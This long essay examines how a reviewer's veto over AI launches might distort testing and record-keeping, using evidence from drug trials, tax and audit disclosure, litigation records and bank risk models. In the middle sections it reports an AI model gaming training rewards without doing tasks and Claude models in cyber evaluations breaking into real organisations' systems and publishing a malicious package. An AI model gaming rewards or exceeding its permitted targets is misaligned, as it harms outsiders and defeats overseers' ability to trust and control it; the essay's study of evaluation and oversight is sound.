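A known pass mark also tempts companies to push their results over it. In drug trials, a result usually passes if its P value is below 5 per cent, meaning that a useless drug would produce a difference at least as large less than one time in 20. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) examines 3,953 phase II results and 3,664 phase III results from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, for signs of this. If companies were adjusting analyses until they just passed, results should bunch just on the passing side of the mark. Other researchers have found such bunching in academic journals in biology, economics and business.

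Adda and colleagues found no spike in the registry's results just above the threshold for statistical significance. They did find a milder irregularity in phase III trials by smaller companies, where the number of results jumps at the threshold and stays high beyond it, which suggests that some of these companies left failed results out of the registry. They found no significant jump for the ten largest companies or for secondary outcomes, on which less money depends.

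In trials sponsored by industry, the share of significant results rose from 45.7 per cent in phase II to 70.6 per cent in phase III. In trials sponsored by universities and government agencies, it stayed at about 35 per cent. Companies might have tampered with the later trials, or they might have dropped weak drugs after phase II. To distinguish between these explanations, Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials with later trials of the same drug for the same condition and estimated how the chance of continuing depended on the early result. They then calculated what phase III results would look like if dropping weak drugs were the only cause of the rise.

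For the ten largest companies, that explained all but 3.4 points of a 21.9-point rise, and the remainder could be chance. For smaller companies, part of a 25.8-point rise remained unexplained. These unexplained amounts are rough estimates, because the method assumes that a drug's expected result is the same in both phases after adjusting for differences between trials. The method also uses a public registry, which may be less complete than the FDA's files.

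Dropping a weak drug early is mostly good, since it spares patients a pointless trial. Henry and Ottaviani's model also predicts that a firm that pays for its own research will do this. For AI, the difference between large and small companies is probably the more useful finding. Adda and colleagues suggest that small companies have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose, and that large ones can more easily give up on a drug because they have others to work on. The leading AI developers have plenty of reputation to lose. But each depends heavily on one or two main models at a time, and in that respect a refusal would affect them more like a small drug company than a large one.

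### Harms that no trial was looking for

In all of these trials, the company wanted to find a benefit. A small or careless trial is likely to miss a real benefit, so a company that believes in its drug has reason to pay for a large one. In Turner and colleagues' comparison, the median antidepressant trial grew from about 148 patients for the older drugs to about 440 for the newer ones. The company has the opposite incentive with side effects, because a small or careless trial is also likely to miss those, and the company benefits when it does.

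The best-known case is rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx and the FDA approved for arthritis in May 1999. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* reports that the trials' design had excluded many patients with heart disease, even though they were among those most likely to take the drug. The paper examined the records of older arthritis patients in Western Australia. Of those taking arthritis medicine in 2000, 68.8 per cent were also taking medicine for heart or circulatory disease.

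The first strong warning that Vioxx might cause heart attacks came from Merck's VIGOR trial, which was designed to find out whether the drug caused fewer serious stomach injuries than an older painkiller, naproxen. Among the trial's 8,076 patients, those on Vioxx had about half as many of these injuries. But 0.5 per cent of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, against 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen, or roughly 20 people against 4. In a trial a tenth of the size, the difference would have been about two against none, too small to stand out. As *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* explains, VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The VIGOR researchers favoured the second explanation.

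The FDA received VIGOR's results in June 2000. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, scientists urged the agency to request more safety trials, but it did not. Warnings about heart attacks and strokes went onto the label in April 2002. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* dates the decisive evidence to September 2004, when the APPROVe trial found more heart attacks and strokes on Vioxx than on placebo after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug that month. APPROVe, too, was run for another purpose, to see whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps. By the time of the withdrawal, more than 80 million people had taken the drug, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*.

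*Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (Heinley, 2006), written for the company, calls any claim of improper conduct in developing or marketing the drug "simply false". The case is instructive even if Merck did nothing improper. A missing trial would have kept Vioxx off the market before its approval in May 1999, but afterwards sales could continue without one. For more than four years after VIGOR, nobody had to settle which reading of its results was right.

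Other requirements that don't delay a drug's sale have also been weakly enforced. A 2007 US law requires companies to register their trials and post the results publicly, with fines for those that don't. Turner and colleagues report that more than $5 billion in fines had built up under the law and that the government had not collected them.

### Who chooses the tests for an AI model

No agency has an AI developer's test protocol on file before testing begins. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) counted twelve companies with published policies on how they would evaluate their models for severe risks. These policies are the closest equivalent to a protocol, but a company can rewrite its policy after seeing how a model performs.

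Outsiders do take part in AI developers' testing. Anthropic has partner firms build and help run some of its cybersecurity tests, because they can offer more varied scenarios and an independent assessment. In October 2025 METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's risk experiments for the gpt-oss models, along with OpenAI's response, which is a little like an agency commenting on a trial design. The widest access so far came in a pilot study in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. All of this depended on the companies' consent, which a veto might have made harder to get.

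A company can benefit from running a weak capability evaluation, as it can from a weak trial for side effects, because a weak test is less likely to find a problem. A weak test of a drug's benefit hurts the company that runs it, so the FDA's experience with proof of benefit is too encouraging a guide. Vioxx is a closer comparison. If a reviewer demands "an evaluation for biological risk" and leaves the design to the developer, the developer may submit something like VIGOR's evidence on heart attacks, which was real data from a trial that could not settle the question.

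### How hard the testers try

A model's score depends on the tools, instructions and number of attempts that testers give it. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Dose plays a roughly similar role in a drug trial, since too low a dose will hide both benefit and harm. But an FDA reviewer can find the dose in the trial protocol, whereas elicitation involves dozens of small choices.

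The number of attempts alone can change a test's conclusion. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten and its attempts are independent. It will look fairly harmless if it gets one try, but it will succeed at least once in 65 per cent of cases with ten tries and in more than 99 per cent with fifty. The figure for fifty tries is the one that matters if an attacker can tell when an attempt has worked and can keep trying.

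Refusals raise a similar difficulty. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company runs these tests without the filters that protect the public versions, because it wants to measure what the underlying model can do. But the models in those tests still had their safety training and were not the "helpful-only" versions that Anthropic sometimes uses. There can be good reasons for using either version, but a reviewer would want to know which one produced a low score, because a model that declined to attack may have been able to.

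Some groups have begun to write down what a developer should disclose. METR staff contributed to two standards, according to METR (2025). STREAM sets out the information companies should share to show how rigorous their evaluations are, and AEF-1 covers the independence and access of outside evaluators. At that time STREAM covered mainly chemical and biological weapons.

Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for the test to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. Anthropic's first cybersecurity evaluations, in February 2025, used a set of 40 challenges called Cybench, and the company has since added harder tests, including two that measure whether a model can find unknown weaknesses in software. A low score on an easy test of a dangerous ability is reassuring, since a model that fails the easy version is unlikely to pass a harder one. Once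 a model passes the easy test, the developer needs a harder one to show where the model's ability stops. The developer can then reasonably drop the old test, but if nothing replaces it, the developer no longer has that evidence of safety.

### A model changes while the tests are running

The comparison with drugs fails most clearly on timing. The tablet sold in a pharmacy is chemically the same as the one tested in the phase III trial, but a developer may keep training a model after testing it, so a test result strictly applies only to the saved version that was tested. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that its model Mythos Preview was finding ways to collect rewards in training without doing the assigned tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. The behavior had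 appeared within those three days, so a test of the earlier version might have shown no sign of it.

A protocol for an AI model therefore cannot name a finished product, but it could specify the testing method, the pass mark and the amount of further training after which the developer must test again. A reviewer of AI models could check results more easily than the FDA, which can reanalyse a company's data but can hardly repeat a trial with thousands of patients. With access to the saved version of the model and the testing software, the reviewer could rerun many evaluations within days and try a stronger method of eliciting the model's capabilities.

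### When stopping the tests is the safe choice

Developers sometimes test less for reasons other than avoiding bad news. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar accidents. It found warning signs and stopped all of these evaluations the same day. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, it found six in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment had left the connection open. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers.

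A drug trial that is injuring patients ought to stop, and so did these tests, because continuing them would have put more outsiders at risk. Anthropic restarted its internal tests after what it called a brief pause. On 31 August it announced that external tests of unreleased models had resumed too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) and Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* also reported this. By then Anthropic had built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave the test environment and ends the task. It had also asked outside testers to seal their environments, check them before every evaluation, state exactly which targets were allowed, and watch each run live.

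These precautions are sensible, but they also change the test. A model may score lower than it would have in June if it has no internet access and its run ends when it goes outside the permitted targets. Anthropic says it will work with testers on cases that need the internet, so an outside evaluator who wants the more realistic test has to agree on terms with the company whose model is being tested. That negotiation would be much more delicate if the evaluator held a veto.

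Almost everything known about the pause comes from Anthropic, which said it was planning an independent review with METR. But the company gave a specific reason, described what it had changed and started testing again within about six weeks. A reviewer could ask for those things whenever a developer stops a test on safety grounds, and ask whether the developer released or expanded the use of any model in the meantime.

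### Signs that a developer is testing less

The easiest way to spot a missing test is to compare a model's file with the previous model's. If an evaluation appears only in the earlier file, the developer should be able to say whether the test was saturated, unsafe or too expensive, and what now covers the same danger. A test with a similar name may not be a replacement, so the reviewer needs to check that it can detect the ability the old one measured and is hard enough that the new model could fail it. A list of every evaluation that staff started, including those they abandoned, also helps.

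Weaker elicitation is harder to notice because the test's name stays the same. Developers should explain any reduction from one model to the next in the number of attempts, the tools, the time limit or the hours that specialists spent on the instructions. Running the current procedure on an older model whose ability is already known is a useful check. If the older model scores worse than it did a year ago, the procedure has become weaker, and a reassuring score for the new model deserves little trust. A new model that does much better at ordinary programming but no better on a hacking test should also prompt questions, although the difference could be real.

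The file doesn't show which questions nobody asked, so the reviewer has to look outside it. The Vioxx case suggests comparing the people in the tests with the people who will use the product, and taking odd results seriously even when the test had a different purpose. AI developers' records may already contain a warning like the heart attacks in the VIGOR trial. The earliest of Anthropic's break-ins dated from April, but neither the company nor its partner noticed them until Anthropic searched for them in July. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. It has since added a test of what the model does when the environment is misconfigured and the task has no permitted solution.

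## What gets written down: evidence from audit and tax practice

Anthropic could find the April break-ins in July because it still had the logs of its test runs. A veto probably wouldn't make such logs disappear, because software writes them automatically and engineers need them to fix faults. Records of people's judgments about a test are easier to omit. Someone has to choose to write down an engineer's doubt about a low score, or a manager's reason for accepting it, and the launch can go ahead either way.

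A developer's written doubts about a test are useful to a reviewer but can also be used against the developer. Suppose an engineer notes that the testers gave up too early and that the model could probably do better. A reviewer who reads this knows which test to repeat, but also has grounds for refusing the launch. If the model later causes harm, the note is evidence in court that the company knew of the risk, whereas a company without such a note can say that nobody had thought of it.

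Tax and accounting offer unusually good evidence on what firms write down, because the law in both fields requires them to record doubts about their own work. Researchers can sometimes compare those records with what the firm did or with what came out later.

### Doubts that the tax authority can read

US companies often claim tax benefits that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) might reject. Since 2007, accounting rules have required them to disclose their reserves for these uncertain positions in their public accounts. The published figure is a worldwide total, so the IRS could see that a company had doubts but not which items on its US return they concerned. In 2010 the IRS introduced Schedule UTP, a form that requires companies to list and describe to the IRS each federal tax position for which they have booked a reserve.

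After that, reserves fell. Companies might have stopped claiming doubtful benefits, as the IRS hoped, or kept claiming them but stopped recording the doubt. Towery (2017), in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting*, used confidential tax returns from 2007 to 2011 to determine which had happened. At first, only companies with at least $100 million in assets had to file the form, so Towery could compare their behavior before and after the requirement, and compare them with smaller companies.

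Companies that had to file the form reported lower reserves but did not claim fewer tax benefits. Reserves fell more among companies that the IRS audits continually, which could be most certain that someone would read the form. Towery concludes that companies changed their accounts to avoid listing tax positions on it.

Wu (2022) offers a more charitable explanation, that companies had been reserving more than they needed and their reserves became more accurate once the form existed. *Does Schedule UTP Have Uniform Long-Run Effects on Corporate Tax Planning?* found that companies reported lower uncertain tax benefits while the rate of tax they paid in cash stayed the same, which fits either account. Both may be right about different companies, because an outside reader gives careful companies a reason to delete doubts they never took seriously and nervous companies a reason to delete real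 ones. It is hard to tell from the forms which happened. *Reactions to Schedule UTP*, in Strategic Finance, reports that about half of the companies that filed listed a single position, and describes this as surprising because reserves typically came to 1 or 2 per cent of total assets.

The IRS can challenge a tax position but cannot stop a company from taking it, so these companies had less at stake than a developer facing a veto. They also had to justify a missing reserve to an outside auditor. An AI developer has no such auditor for its written concerns, so the tax evidence may understate how far a developer would go to avoid recording them.

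The form's main weakness was that, in most cases, a company had to list a tax position only if it had already recorded a doubt about it. An AI rule could easily have the same weakness. If a developer had to send the reviewer only the results its staff had marked as concerning, staff could mark fewer results. Requiring the developer to send every test result would remove that option.

### Whether it pays to admit a weakness

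Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, requires US public companies and their auditors to state each year whether the company's internal controls work. Internal controls are the checks that keep accounts reliable, such as a rule that a second person must approve large payments. The law's term for the most serious kind of failing is "material weakness".

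An outsider who reads a clean report usually cannot tell whether the company has good controls or has kept quiet about bad ones. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, avoided this problem by studying companies that later had to correct their published accounts because weak controls had caused errors. These companies all had a weakness when they made the errors, so any clean report they issued then was wrong. Only 32.4 per cent had reported a weakness at the time, and the share declined over the years.

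Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed outside capital, were larger, or paid their auditors more for work other than auditing. They were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health, their auditors had put in more effort, or they had recently changed their auditor or management. Those changes may have mattered because newcomers had no earlier clean report to defend. Some of the companies that did not report a weakness may not have found it. The sample contains only companies that corrected their accounts, so the 32.4 per cent cannot be taken as the rate for companies in general.

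A low rate of reporting would be puzzling if the authorities punished companies for failing to report weaknesses. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) checked whether the authorities did so, using 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a weakness beforehand and 525 had not, according to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. When correcting their accounts, 314 of the 525 admitted that they had had weaknesses. So about 30 per cent of the 448 companies known to have had a weakness had reported one beforehand, close to the share in the earlier study.

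Companies that had given a warning were 5 to 10 per cent more likely to face class-action lawsuits than those that had not, 15 to 26 per cent more likely to lose a top executive and 6 to 9 per cent more likely to change auditor. The Securities and Exchange Commission was about 6 per cent more likely to take action against them, though Rice and colleagues call the evidence on this weaker. These comparisons account for the size and length of the misreporting and for the stock market's reaction. The pattern also held where the misreporting showed signs of being deliberate. Rice and colleagues suggest that a company that has reported a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that it knew nothing.

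This doesn't prove that honesty is a mistake, because the study leaves out companies that reported a weakness, repaired it and never had to correct their accounts. It therefore includes the drawbacks of honesty but misses its main benefit. The companies that gave warnings may also have had worse problems in ways that the comparison did not capture. But an executive deciding what to sign is likely to notice the lawsuits and not the errors that honesty prevented.

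For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a reviewer who treats a documented concern as proof of recklessness but attributes an accident to bad luck if no concern was documented. Investigators are inclined to do this after an accident because the documented concern is the evidence they have.

### Textron and the doubts that lawyers leave out

How outside access affects what lawyers write was at issue in *Textron Inc. et al. v. U.S* (2009), decided by the First Circuit, a US federal appeals court. Textron, an aerospace and defence conglomerate, kept spreadsheets of items on its tax return that the IRS might challenge. Each entry gave the amount in dispute and the percentage chance that the IRS would win, and Textron multiplied the two to get its reserve. With $10 million in dispute and a 40 per cent chance, for example, the reserve would be $4 million. Some entries put the IRS's chance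 at 100 per cent.

The IRS could have used the spreadsheets to decide which parts of Textron's return to examine, since the return ran to more than 4,000 pages. It asked for them after finding nine transactions of a type that it treats as a possible tax shelter. Textron had shown the spreadsheets to its auditor, Ernst & Young, but refused to give them to the IRS, citing the protection that US law gives to lawyers' preparations for litigation. The Supreme Court recognized that protection in 1947, partly because without it "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten".

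The court ruled against Textron by three votes to two. The majority said that this danger could not arise here, because securities law and auditing rules require listed companies to prepare such papers no matter who might later read them. The two dissenting judges replied that the law requires only a total reserve and some support for it, and does not specify the papers' form or detail, so lawyers who expected the IRS to read their doubts would write fewer of them down. The dissenting judges were especially concerned about the notes and memoranda behind the spreadsheets, in which Textron's tax lawyers gave their opinions on the percentages.

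Both sides were arguing from incentives. Schedule UTP took effect the following year, and Towery's results give the dissent some support, because reserves shrank even though companies still had to book them and satisfy their auditors. The results show only that the amounts changed, not whether lawyers explained them less fully. The legal profession did expect the ruling to matter. Mondaq's *Textron En Banc Reversal* advised taxpayers to pay "even stricter attention" to how they prepared their papers, which could make the papers either better or blander.

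An AI developer might keep a similar spreadsheet, listing each capability threshold with the staff's estimate of the chance that a model had crossed it, and this would be the most useful page in the file. A rule could require the developer to produce the spreadsheet, as the majority in Textron assumed the law required that company to produce its own. But staff who knew that an entry of 40 per cent would stop the launch might enter 15 per cent instead, or replace the number with the word "unlikely".

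### Google's deleted chats

Companies can also keep doubts out of the record by choosing where staff discuss them. The ABA Journal reports that from 2008 Google deleted employees' chat messages after 24 hours unless someone had switched on a setting to preserve them. The Justice Department, which was suing Google, said in a court filing that the setting was off by default for every one-on-one chat and that the deletions continued until 8 February 2023.

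Judge James Donato ruled on the practice in March 2023, in lawsuits over Google's app store. He accepted that Google had been free to run a chat service "with any retention period of its choosing" (Courthouse News). But a company must preserve relevant evidence once it faces a lawsuit, and Sidley's *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* recounts that Google had largely left employees to decide which chats were relevant. Donato found that Google had let messages disappear to keep them out of the case. Google produced about 52,271 more chats at his direction. eDiscovery Today's *Google Sanctioned for Google Chat Spoliation* (2023) quotes his finding that employees had discussed the risk of preserving chats that a court might later see.

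In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, hearing the government's case over Google's search engine, wrote that the company had "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". The training, which Google called "Communicate with Care", involved adding lawyers to messages and marking them as privileged, according to the Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence*. Google has denied mishandling evidence. Mehta imposed no sanctions because he could find Google liable without assuming anything about the missing chats.

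The findings concern one company that faced an unusual number of lawsuits, and the judges were deciding what Google owed its opponents in court, not what a developer would owe a reviewer. Under Donato's distinction, Google's duty to preserve records began with the lawsuits, and it was free to delete them before then. The same rule would still be a problem for a veto, because the conversations that matter most to a reviewer take place while staff are interpreting a test, months before any dispute. Developers would have no duty to keep those conversations under the ordinary law of evidence, so a veto would need a record-keeping duty that starts with the testing.

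Staff have good reasons to want some informal conversation. Engineers make bad guesses, joke and change their minds, and they may think less freely if a regulator could read every message. A dated note of the conclusion, the main objection and why it was rejected would give a reviewer most of what they need from a deleted chat.

### Legal privilege as a refuge

Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep confidential the communications in which it seeks or receives legal advice. This has a sound purpose, since a developer that is unsure whether a release would break the law should ask a lawyer and describe the facts honestly. But if an AI rule exempts privileged material from review, a manager can keep sensitive analysis from reviewers by having a lawyer commission the assessment of a borderline result. The frank discussion is then part of the legal advice, and the technical file contains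 only the score.

The Justice Department's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Sanction Google* (2022) similarly alleges that Google told employees to shield ordinary business documents by presenting them as requests for legal advice. This is one party's claim, but judges later made related criticisms. Judge Leonie Brinkema, who heard the digital advertising case, spoke in August 2024 of a "clear abuse of privilege", according to PYMNTS's *Judge Accuses Google of 'Clear Abuse' in Antitrust Case* (2024).

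Copying a lawyer on an engineering memo does not turn it into legal advice. In Textron, the First Circuit said that the related protection for litigation papers does not cover everything that lawyers prepare or review. Someone has to read a document to check whether the company has properly claimed privilege over it, but the claim is a reason for not letting the reviewer read it. A judge or a neutral lawyer can decide, but that takes time. The developer has a reason to claim privilege sparingly if the launch must wait for the decision. Otherwise, even a weak claim may keep the document from the reviewer until after the launch.

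An honest developer may also have to refuse to show a reviewer some documents. The trial court in Textron held that the company had given up attorney-client privilege over its spreadsheets by showing their contents to Ernst & Young. A developer that shows a lawyer's memo to a reviewer could lose the right to withhold it from people who sue. This may help explain why Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with METR puts legally privileged information off limits, as Reuters reports. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, however, describes privileged information only as something METR may have to leave out of what it publishes. The difference matters because an evaluator can take into account a memo it has read, even if it cannot publish it.

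Developers could avoid much of the problem by keeping technical findings and legal advice in separate documents. The technical team would write an assessment of what the tests show, which would be neither written by lawyers nor addressed to them. The lawyers would write separately about what the law requires. The reviewer would get the full technical assessment.

### What Anthropic gained by writing its reasons down

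In May 2025 Anthropic activated protections it calls ASL-3, which include filters against misuse for chemical and biological weapons and measures against theft of the model. It then wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed these protections met its own standard. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes the effect from inside the company. Karnofsky worked on the report and later led the rewriting of the policy behind it.

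The writers had to gather information from many parts of the company in one place, which Karnofsky says made it much easier for them to see where the biggest weaknesses were and which parts of the argument mattered most. Anthropic regularly has to decide whether to exempt a customer from the filters or change how the filters work. After the report was published, people in these discussions often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky thinks this discourages changes that would increase risk, though it doesn't rule out any particular change.

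This is one employee's favorable account of his own project, but it shows a company benefiting from a candid record for reasons unrelated to punishment. A developer that kept thin records to get past a reviewer would lose that benefit, and its managers would understand their safeguards less well.

But no outside body could have used the ASL-3 report to stop a launch, and Karnofsky himself thinks consequences affect candor. He expects honesty to be easier in Anthropic's newer risk reports, which describe the level of risk, than in a document meant to show that the company has met a standard. A veto would bring that difficulty back and make it worse. The developer might then write one document for its engineers and another for the reviewer.

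When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of a review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and written and spoken answers to questions. The internal draft is valuable because it already existed, whereas the answers were produced for METR. Once staff know that a reviewer with a veto reads every internal draft, they may write later drafts for that reviewer, or raise their most awkward objections in person instead of in writing.

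### When scrutiny produces too much paper

A veto could also make a developer write far more than it needs to. Douglas Carmichael, a former chief auditor of the US body that oversees auditors, testified in Textron that auditors have to record in their papers what they did to comply with auditing standards. The papers thus support the auditor's opinion and also protect the auditor. If an inspector assumes that an unrecorded check never happened, a prudent auditor will record every check, including trivial ones.

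An AI developer would face the same pressure under a rule that blocks launches by default when evidence is missing. Each extra log, checklist or meeting note makes it harder for the reviewer to call the file incomplete, and the company pays little for storage. Engineers also have a personal reason to write more down, because no one can accuse them of missing something if they attach a warning to every result.

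Some of the extra documentation is useful because it gives the reviewer evidence that would otherwise not exist. But producing it takes time from people who could be testing. Karnofsky worries that safety rules can divert staff from more important work, and that people who find a requirement unreasonable will follow its wording but neglect its purpose.

Routine notes also use up the reviewer's attention. If a reviewer has time to read 100 notes and a file holds 50, three of which contain serious warnings, the reviewer can read them all and find all three warnings. If staff add 950 routine notes and the reviewer reads 100 of the 1,000 at random, there is a 73 per cent chance of missing all three. In practice, reviewers search for suspicious words and can now use AI systems to read the notes, which helps a good deal with volume. It helps less if every note carries the same cautious sentence,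 because a search can't identify which authors meant it.

Padding is harder to measure than failure to report. Rice and Weber could count the companies that failed to report a weakness, because later corrections proved that the weakness existed. To count padding, someone has to judge which pages were unnecessary, and an investigator may later need a page that looks useless today. The case for expecting padding rests mostly on incentives.

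The two pressures can also affect the same file. A strict default rewards a developer for submitting a lot, while the fear of refusal discourages it from submitting anything damaging. The easiest way to respond to both is to describe the procedure at length and the conclusion briefly. The reviewer would then receive hundreds of pages on how the team ran a test and one sentence on what it thought of the result.

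### Signs of a thin or padded record

The simplest thing for a reviewer to look for is a decision without a dated reason. If a score came in on Monday and the launch went ahead on Friday, the file should contain a note written between those days explaining why the score was acceptable. A note written three weeks later may be accurate, but its author already knew how the launch had gone. A document's edit history can show whether someone removed an objection or softened a probability before the reviewer saw it.

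A reviewer has reason to ask why lawyers are copied on technical documents, particularly if they receive every document and never reply. Some evaluations do raise legal issues, so the trend is more informative than any single message. A reviewer could ask for a count of evaluation documents marked as privileged, by team and by month, without seeing their contents. A sharp rise after the veto came into force would suggest that analysis was moving into privileged documents.

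A padded file is long but describes few consequences. In real testing, something usually goes wrong: a tool fails, two specialists disagree about a score, or the team has to repeat a run. A 30-page file in which somebody changed a test, delayed a step or lost an argument is more believable than a thousand pages in which none of this happened. The reviewer can ask the developer to name the three strongest reasons against the launch and show where each appears in the older documents. If none of them appears, staff either thought of them that day or had been discussing them outside those documents.

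Towery knew that the change was in the reporting because reserves fell while tax claims did not. A reviewer could make a similar check by tracking the number of concerns that staff record for each model alongside the model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards. If staff record half as many concerns about a new model that is more capable than the last and has the same safeguards, the drop probably reflects a change in what they write down rather than in how worried they are.

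## How borderline results are reported: evidence from bank risk models and AI thresholds

A developer that runs the right tests and keeps full notes still has to decide how to report a borderline result. If an outside body can veto the launch, that decision may determine whether the launch goes ahead.

Large banks have made similar judgments since 2007, when regulators began letting them use their own estimates of loan risk in setting the capital they must hold. Researchers can check banks' judgments in ways they cannot yet check AI developers', because several banks often estimate the risk of the same borrower, and within a year or so it is clear whether the borrower has defaulted.

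### How a bank's estimate sets its own capital

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have invested or left in the business. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, so regulators require a minimum. Shareholders tend to prefer less of it, because the same profit then gives a higher return on what they have invested. Basel I, the international rules of 1988, calculated the minimum by counting a loan to a company at 100 per cent of its value, whether the company was strong or weak. Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks with approved models give each loan its own percentage, called a risk weight. This weight depends heavily on the bank's own estimate of the borrower's chance of defaulting within a year.

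A small change in a risk estimate can substantially reduce the capital a bank must hold. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) gives an example in which lowering the estimated chance of default from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent cuts the risk weight from 90 to 75 per cent. If the bank must hold capital equal to 8 per cent of the weighted amount, a $100 million loan then needs $6 million of capital instead of $7.2 million, although the borrower has not changed. The lower estimate is also hard to disprove. If the bank has 100 such borrowers and one defaults that year, the result is consistent with either figure.

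Supervisors have to approve banks' risk models, but many banks have more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters. Someone reviewing AI systems would have fewer numbers to check, but would not have a yearly count of loan defaults to compare them with.

### Two banks, one borrower

German banks moved to the new system gradually because supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time. A firm might therefore have loans from two large banks, one that had already moved its loan to the new system and one still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default, but only the first bank's estimate affected its capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this overlap to measure how the capital rule affected the estimates.

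The data came from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million and ran until 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 had applied to use their own models, and those 45 banks held about half of the loans. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not. For a typical borrower, this cut the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

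Borrowers under the new system defaulted more often than the banks' lower estimates had predicted. The same banks did not underestimate defaults in this way for loans still under the old system. Behn and colleagues' rough calculation is that required capital would have been €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent, higher if the formula had used actual default rates. The gap appeared in every year of the data, in recovery as well as recession. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the new system, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky. This evidence is less direct, because the researchers had to work out the interest rates from repayment patterns and firms' accounts.

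Default estimates for existing loans did not fall significantly when their portfolios moved to the new system, so it appears that nobody went back and lowered them. Estimates fell further short of actual default rates for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues, who say their paper is not about outright fraud, think the capital rule made the models less accurate by changing banks' incentives. For instance, a bank has less reason to include a loan officer's doubts about a firm's managers in its model, and a supervisor will struggle to notice that they are missing.

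Something similar could happen at an AI developer without anyone altering a score. Staff could choose a slightly harder version of a task, a stricter definition of success or a comparison group that makes the model's help look small. Each choice might be defensible, and the people making it might believe in it.

### Different estimates for the same loan

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan. A federal programme required banks that were adopting Basel II to report their risk estimates for such loans every quarter. Plosser and Santos compared each bank's estimate with the median estimate for the same loan, using data on 14,870 loans and 15 banks from 2010 to 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25 per cent below the median, while another's were 69 per cent above it.

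Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimate of a borrower's chance of default was on average 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the estimates could be as much as one percentage point lower at banks with little capital than at banks with plenty.

The link between low capital and optimistic estimates also held within individual banks over time, so fixed differences in optimism between banks can't explain it. Low-capital banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates they charged, which suggests that the people setting the rates may have known things that the models left out. The published version of the paper, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reaches the same conclusions.

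This study compares the banks' estimates with one another, not with actual defaults, so it cannot show which estimate was right. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when the estimates did not yet determine their capital. They had a reason to develop favourable models, but would benefit from them only later.

The German and US studies differ on which borrowers' risk banks understate most. Behn and colleagues find the greatest underestimation for the safest borrowers, whereas Plosser and Santos find that capital has a stronger effect on estimates for riskier ones. Both studies explain their finding by the shape of the Basel formula, in which the risk weight rises quickly at first and then more slowly as estimated risk increases. A small cut in the estimate therefore saves a lot of capital on a safe borrower, while the bank needs a bigger cut to save the same amount on a risky one.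 Both findings may be correct, since the studies measure different things, but the formula's shape is not strong evidence for either because it has been used to explain opposite patterns.

Banks agree more closely about the risk of borrowers whom outsiders can assess. In the US data, a bank's shortage of capital had less effect on its risk estimates for publicly listed companies. In the German data, the results were weaker for the very few firms with an outside credit rating. This suggests that a reviewer's own comparison test could discourage a developer from shading its results, even if the test covered only some of them. Biological evaluations might need such a check most, because developers have security reasons to keep the details private.

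### Models that changed between stress tests

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. European banks calculate their losses with their own models and supervisors then challenge the results, while the US Federal Reserve publishes results from models it runs itself. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, examined whether European banks had adjusted their models between the 2014 and 2016 tests to make their projected losses look smaller.

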